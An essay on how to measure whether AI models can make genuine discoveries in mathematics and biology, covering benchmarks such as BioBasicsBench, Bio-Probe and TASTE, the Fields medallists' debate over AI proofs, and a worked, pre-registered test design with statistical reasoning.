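Slow checking also limits how much practice a model can get. One pass through the problems in Nvidia's reinforcement learning for the IMO required about 150,000 graded attempts. A laboratory that tests 44 reactions in five rounds provides far fewer results to learn from. Simulated experiments are much faster, but a model can learn from them only about effects that someone has programmed in. Mathematics gives models far more corrections to learn from, which may be part of the reason they have made more visible progress there than in biology.

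### Skill with messy data

Running a laboratory takes more than knowledge of biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 95 per cent of the marks on the theory paper of the 2023 biology olympiad, but the best model on LifeSciBench passed only 36.1 per cent of the tasks, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research*. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of expert-written tasks based on real research. The tasks include reconciling conflicting results, designing experiments and fixing tests that don't work. The comparison is rough, because the models differed and the olympiad gave marks for partly correct answers. Still, one would expect such a gap if research requires more than a good knowledge of textbook biology.

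In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI built it because other benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

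To check whether a sample contains a certain piece of DNA, a scientist may try to copy that piece, run the product through a gel and look for a band at the expected position. Pictures in published papers usually show a clear band, but at the bench the band may be missing, and the scientist has to work out whether the DNA was absent, the copying reaction failed or the sample leaked out of its slot. If a control sample known to contain the DNA also shows no band, the experiment has probably failed and can't show whether the original sample contained the DNA. An olympiad paper can test whether someone knows this rule, but a scientist also has to notice when to apply it.

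OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on BioBasicsBench, but that models still have weaknesses in this work. The benchmark is large enough to detect big improvements but not small ones. For a model that solves about half of 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5/100)), so a lead of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance.

Interpreting data also differs from producing it. In the cloning study, two companies built a robot that could follow a protocol written in plain English. An improved method's gain over the standard one was similar whether the robot did the work (2.13-fold) or people did (2.39-fold). But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. OpenAI suggests that the causes may include imprecise handling of liquids and poorly calibrated temperatures. Experienced laboratory workers often learn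 such details through practice and seldom write them down.

Newer systems both propose experiments and interpret the results. One example is Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that appeared in Nature in May 2026. According to Clinical Laboratory International, some of Robin's agents search the literature, while another analyses laboratory results and proposes what to do next. Such a system can revise a bad hypothesis after an experiment contradicts it, which the co-scientist had no opportunity to do in Penadés's test.

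Because an experiment may take days or months, choosing the next one well would save more time than analysing the last one quickly. OpenAI has begun to test this skill with Bio-Probe, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that they had not shared publicly, so the model cannot look them up. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis. Someone tossing a coin would get 14 or more of the 21 right about 9 per cent of the time, so a model would need at least 15 right before luck became an unlikely explanation. The academics had also already thought of the hypotheses and found them worth testing, so Bio-Probe does not measure whether a model can do this itself.

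## What a test of discovery has to measure

Bio-Probe, First Proof and Albert all give a model something to investigate, so none tests whether it can choose its own question. A complete test would have to establish that a result is new, correct and important. It would also have to record who chose the question, how much people helped, how many attempts the model made and what they cost.

| What to establish | Design that addresses it | Weakness that remains |
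|---|---|---|
| The result is new | Specialists look for the closest earlier work | They can miss unpublished work and work in other fields |
| It is correct | Formal proof, or a repeat by another laboratory | The formal statement may be wrong, and repeats can share a fault |
| It matters | Blind ratings, then a count of who builds on it | Experts disagree, and the count takes years |
| The model chose the question | The testers name only a field | Published papers already suggest many questions |
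| People gave little help | Full records, and runs with and without each hint | Help can enter through training |
| Attempts and cost | Advance registration of every run | Developers may have run trials before registering |

### Novelty and correctness

Anyone can produce a correct and almost certainly new result by multiplying two random fifty-digit numbers, but nobody cares about the answer. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary published a month before the IMO medals, makes the same point about research. Combining a few well-known facts can easily produce a correct new finding, but finding one that matters is hard. It predicts that experts will argue for years over whether AI has produced "useful" or even "novel" ideas, because researchers judge such things partly by beauty and fashion. For mathematics, this was about half right. People still argue about how new the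 ideas in AI proofs are and who deserves credit for them, but nobody disputes that the Riemann hypothesis matters.

A yes-or-no verdict on novelty doesn't show how much an answer adds to earlier work. The three accepted answers to Richard Schwartz's question in First Proof had not been published before, but all three followed his earlier argument. Specialists would give more information by naming the closest earlier work and describing what the solver had to add. They would have to search after the model has answered, since they can't know beforehand what to look for. They should also ask research groups likely to have unpublished results, like the one in Copenhagen.

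Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests judging a human mathematician's paper by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce and giving credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem or creating a concept. Testers could adapt this method by giving an older model the question that a new model answered. If the older model also finds the answer, the result may be new to mathematics, but it isn't evidence of a new ability.

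Formal proofs and repeated experiments are the strongest checks of correctness, but both take a lot of work. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, recommends saving time by showing an argument to two or three other models and asking what is wrong with it, but warns that the models' errors are not independent. If three models each missed 20 per cent of mistakes independently, only 0.8 per cent (0.2³) would get past all three. But if half of the mistakes that each model misses are ones that none of the three can detect, at least 10 per cent get through.

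### Help, attempts and cost

Companies seldom publish a full record of what people contributed. In Scientific American, the mathematician Jim Portegies complains that commercial interest keeps key details private. Google DeepMind, for example, announced AlphaProof's olympiad result in 2024 but did not publish the system's methods in a journal until more than a year later.

Even a full record would not show whether the model needed the help. The RAND commentary also anticipated that it would be hard to say how much of a discovery belongs to a model once researchers have passed an idea back and forth with it. An experiment can answer the question better than an argument about credit. Suppose testers give an expert's hint to 40 runs, chosen at random, and withhold it from another 40. If 12 runs succeed with the hint and 3 without it, the hint raised the success rate from 7.5 to 30 per cent.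 The standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the hint would be the easier setting in which Levent Alpöge started Claude. The testers would need a model with no internet access and a knowledge cutoff before the proof's release. They would still be unable to see some kinds of help, because a company can train a model on the kind of problem it expects the model to face.

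Testers also need a list of every run. Picking the best of several runs raises a score, and a solve rate is meaningless without the failures. Trials run before the test are the hardest to count, because a company may have tried a hundred prompts before it registered the one that worked. Testers can reduce the effect of these earlier trials by choosing the questions only after the company has handed over its final model and prompt, as in the Einstein Test.

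A test also has to measure cost. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents, and a proof by one agent would be better evidence that the model will succeed again on a similar problem. Giving every model the same budget makes results comparable, although companies set their own prices and can change them.

### Whether solving problems is enough

Importance is harder to measure, and in September 2026 mathematicians disagreed publicly about what makes a result important. In the declaration that Tao published on 11 September, the 25 Fields medallists called famous problems "landmarks and lighthouses". They wrote that solving one had always been a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. But they called problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding, and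 feared that AI companies were undermining that goal by mass-producing true-or-false answers.

The declaration came three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Tao had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days.

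The medallists' argument has the same form as the one about olympiad medals. Among people, high olympiad scores go with research ability and solved conjectures go with new understanding, but either connection could fail for a system that reaches the same result in a different way. If the medallists are right, counting solved conjectures can't fully measure discovery. But they don't show that AI proofs lack insight, and the papers that followed from the unit-distance disproof suggest that at least that proof contained some.

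In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn of MIT writes that AI proofs may contain important new ideas but are often cryptic, poorly motivated and full of needless calculation. He regards an impenetrable solution as "barely progress at all". He gives the example of a human mathematician, Shinichi Mochizuki, whose claimed proof of the ABC conjecture has had little influence because other mathematicians have not been able to follow it fully.

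Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. He puts himself in the second group and did not want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong.

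András Juhász of Oxford goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), arguing that solved problems are themselves progress because most of them open up deeper questions and leave behind a proof with techniques that others can study. He compares calls to keep AI away from certain problems to cancer researchers refusing a quick cure because they value the experience of looking for one. The analogy is often weaker for pure mathematics, because a cure helps patients who know nothing about how it works, whereas a theorem is often useful only to people who will build on it.

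Others objected that mathematicians had helped create the situation. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Levent Doğan points out that universities have rewarded published results for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind says he thinks the standard of understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand. He adds that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that would be a discovery too. It would be a discovery about how difficult the problems are, though, and difficult problems are not always important.

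Juhász and Cohn disagree less than they seem to, because Juhász has in mind a proof that people can read. Testers could measure whether people learn from a particular proof by giving it to one group of graduate students, giving another group only the statement of the theorem, and then setting both groups a related problem. If the first group does no better, they have learned little from the proof that they can use. The result would depend on the students and on how well the proof is written, so it would be wise to test a human proof in the same way for comparison.

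Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, proposes giving academic credit for what he calls a motivated explanation. Unlike a proof, which starts with definitions, a motivated explanation introduces each definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, accepts that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations", but thinks a reader can check each new idea by asking whether it is clear where it came from. Testers could ask several readers this question about every new idea in a proof and report how often they agree.

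### The work that comes before the theorem

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to start a machine-learning company, gives an example of what a test of proving would miss. His second-best result, in his view, is Theorem 0.5 in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. He recalls that he knew it was true as soon as he thought of it, and that the proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are in place. The hard part was sensing that some theorem of this kind should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state.

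He later used one of those definitions to help settle a classical conjecture, which did far more for his reputation. He still thinks he was a better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he solved the conjecture. Other researchers have cited the preprint dozens of times, and its language appears in a 700-page book. In a test like First Proof, a model would have received the definitions and the statement and had to write only the few pages of proof.

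This is one man's view of his own career, and it also partly supports the other side. One reason to think the definition is good is that it helped solve a problem other people had posed. Without such problems, it would be harder to tell a fruitful concept from one that is merely elegant.

A test of theory building could withhold the definitions. Bessis says he generalised about a dozen classical papers, so testers could give a model a similar set of papers from another field and ask for a common framework. They could then count how many of the old theorems follow from it, using a proof assistant to confirm each one. A framework that assumes all the old theorems would get full marks, so the scoring would also have to penalise every extra assumption. Even then, a framework might score well without leading to a new theorem.

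### Choosing between research proposals

It is easier to test whether a model can recognise a good question than whether it can ask one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise good questions in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Many questions in this field have no answer that a computer can check.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts. In one prompt, the task was to suggest research that would help when defences do well in tests but fail against unfamiliar attacks in real use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal received scores from four of them, who rated it first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

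Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models on 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the model had to pick the proposal that a researcher preferred. The researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. Baig and colleagues also limited how often any proposal could appear. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers.

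The standard error of the model's score is

√(0.6 × 0.4/92) ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 percentage points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 50 to 70 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals. At the lower end of the interval, the model is guessing.

The score is less impressive because it is the best of nineteen models' scores. If all nineteen had tossed a coin for each pair, the highest score would have been about 60 per cent on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose from 48 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort to 60 at the highest, and it got 58 per cent when it had to score proposals one at a time. The human advantage of 17 points has a standard error of about 7, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

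Fable 5 did much better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, scoring 69 per cent. Together with the overall score, this implies that it agreed with the researchers on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Baig and colleagues told the human raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. The models were given the same instruction but often judged the proposals that way anyway. Removing the prompt raised the models' scores on the same-prompt pairs by 17 points. So part of the low score comes from judging by the wrong criterion, although with 18 pairs even a difference this large is uncertain.

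Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues credited GPT-6.2 Astra with all the main ideas behind their fast network algorithm. A model that can solve a hard problem evidently won't necessarily agree with experts about which problems to work on. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so a score slightly below 50 doesn't mean that a model has bad taste.

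The 77 per cent figure for people applies to clear cases that Baig and colleagues selected for strong confidence and a large difference in score. Before discussion and filtering, two researchers who compared the same proposals agreed only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23 per cent of cases they had different expectations about what would work, and in 21 per cent they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal.

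A commenter in the forum discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 150 minutes, including discussion, for every fifteen proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. The commenter also thought that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web. A person deciding how to spend the next year would take longer and read some of the literature first.

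The test also measures whether a model agrees with experts, who may be wrong. Agreement is a reasonable substitute for correctness in everyday research, but the test would penalise a model for seeing promise in a question that experts undervalue, as Thomas Wolf's ideal discoverer does. A model could score 100 per cent on TASTE and have no better judgement than an average member of the panel.

### Waiting to see what happens

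Later events can show whether the experts were right. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes TastyBench, which measures a paper's importance by how fast it gains citations. This method needs no panel of experts, but citations also depend on fashion and authors' fame. Bessis's preprint never appeared in a journal, and a ranking by citation speed might have missed it in its early years.

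Researchers can also test ideas by carrying them out. In a study cited by Baig and colleagues, Chenglei Si and colleagues had specialists in language technology write research ideas and review them alongside a model's ideas without knowing which were which. In a follow-up, people turned both kinds of idea into finished projects, and the model's ideas lost more of their appeal than the human ones did. Si and colleagues called this an ideation–execution gap. It is a reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas, including the ratings in AInstein.

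The Einstein Test has a forward-looking version, in which a system gets all current knowledge and has to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. No later knowledge exists that could leak into the training data, so testers avoid the main difficulty of training on old texts. But they have no historical answer to compare the result with, and a failure means little unless they say beforehand how long they will wait. The researchers who proposed the test would prefer to start with systems that have already passed the historical version, which no vintage model has come close to doing.

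Tests on public lists of unsolved questions, such as *FrontierMath Erdős*, give faster results, and a model can't have memorised answers that nobody has found. But Cohn explains that people usually compile such lists to invite others into a subject, and that nobody has yet tried to answer many of the questions. A question may have stayed open for forty years because specialists failed to answer it or because nobody tried. A list would be a better benchmark if it recorded who had tried each question and for how long.

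These lists also run out of easy questions. Suppose a model is able to solve 20 of 100 questions and solves 15 of them in the first year. It can then solve only 5 of the remaining 85, so its solve rate in the second year can't exceed 6 per cent, even though the model is as good as before. To compare models fairly, testers would have to give them all the same questions before anyone publishes the answers. And because people compile the lists, such a benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can find a good question by itself.

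### A worked design

One test could cover most of these requirements in a field such as graph theory, the study of networks. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Registration.** A developer hands over its final model and software. An independent organisation then chooses the field and publishes the prompt, the judging rules, the number of runs (200) and the budget ($1,000 per run). The prompt names the field but no problem. Each run must deposit its question, with a paragraph on why the answer would matter, before it starts work on the answer.
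2. **Reporting.** The organisation publishes the log and cost of every run, including those that found nothing. People may restart a run after a technical fault but may not suggest ideas.
3. **Checking.** A proof assistant or referees check each answer. Specialists then look for the closest earlier work and note whether anyone had already asked the question.
4. **Blind judging.** An editor rewrites the surviving results in a common style and mixes them with the same number of unpublished results by human mathematicians. Three specialists score the importance of each one, discuss their disagreements and score again.
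5. **Later use.** After three years, the organisation counts how many of the results other groups have used in their own arguments. A mention in an introduction does not count.

Depositing the question first stops a model from proving whatever is easy and then presenting it as the goal. Mathematicians sometimes set out to prove one thing and find another. Claude's bound on the zeta function's zeros was a valuable by-product of this kind, so the judges should score by-products too, but report them separately.

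Suppose that 120 of the 200 runs end with an answer, 90 of those answers are correct, and 50 of the correct answers are new. Ten of the 50 score at least as high as the median human result. The model then reaches that standard in 5 per cent of runs, with a standard error of 1.5 points, at a cost of $20,000 per result. If the developer had announced only the ten successes, nobody could have calculated the success rate or the cost per result. After three years, other groups might have used four of the ten, compared with five of ten human results with similar scores. Those numbers are too small to show a difference, so the test would need several rounds before comparing later use became informative.

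The specialists might still recognise a model's way of arguing after an editor has changed the style. They might also undervalue a new concept whose uses nobody can see yet, which is why the three-year count is necessary. However, AI systems write papers too and could inflate the count. Even if the model is capable of a discovery on the scale of general relativity, 200 runs in one field are very unlikely to produce one. The design measures whether a model can do the work of a good professional who chooses their own questions.

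The same design could also test whether olympiad scores predict models' success at discovery, which was hardly possible to test while models made no discoveries. The testers would need to include weaker models as well as the leading ones, because the leading models' perfect olympiad scores don't distinguish them from each other. They would also need many models. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 between olympiad score and success in the test would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. With thirty, the interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.79.

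Even a strong correlation between olympiad scores and original discoveries could be misleading, because newer models tend to be better at both. Among children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Testers would therefore have to compare models of the same generation, or give extra olympiad practice to only one of two identical models.
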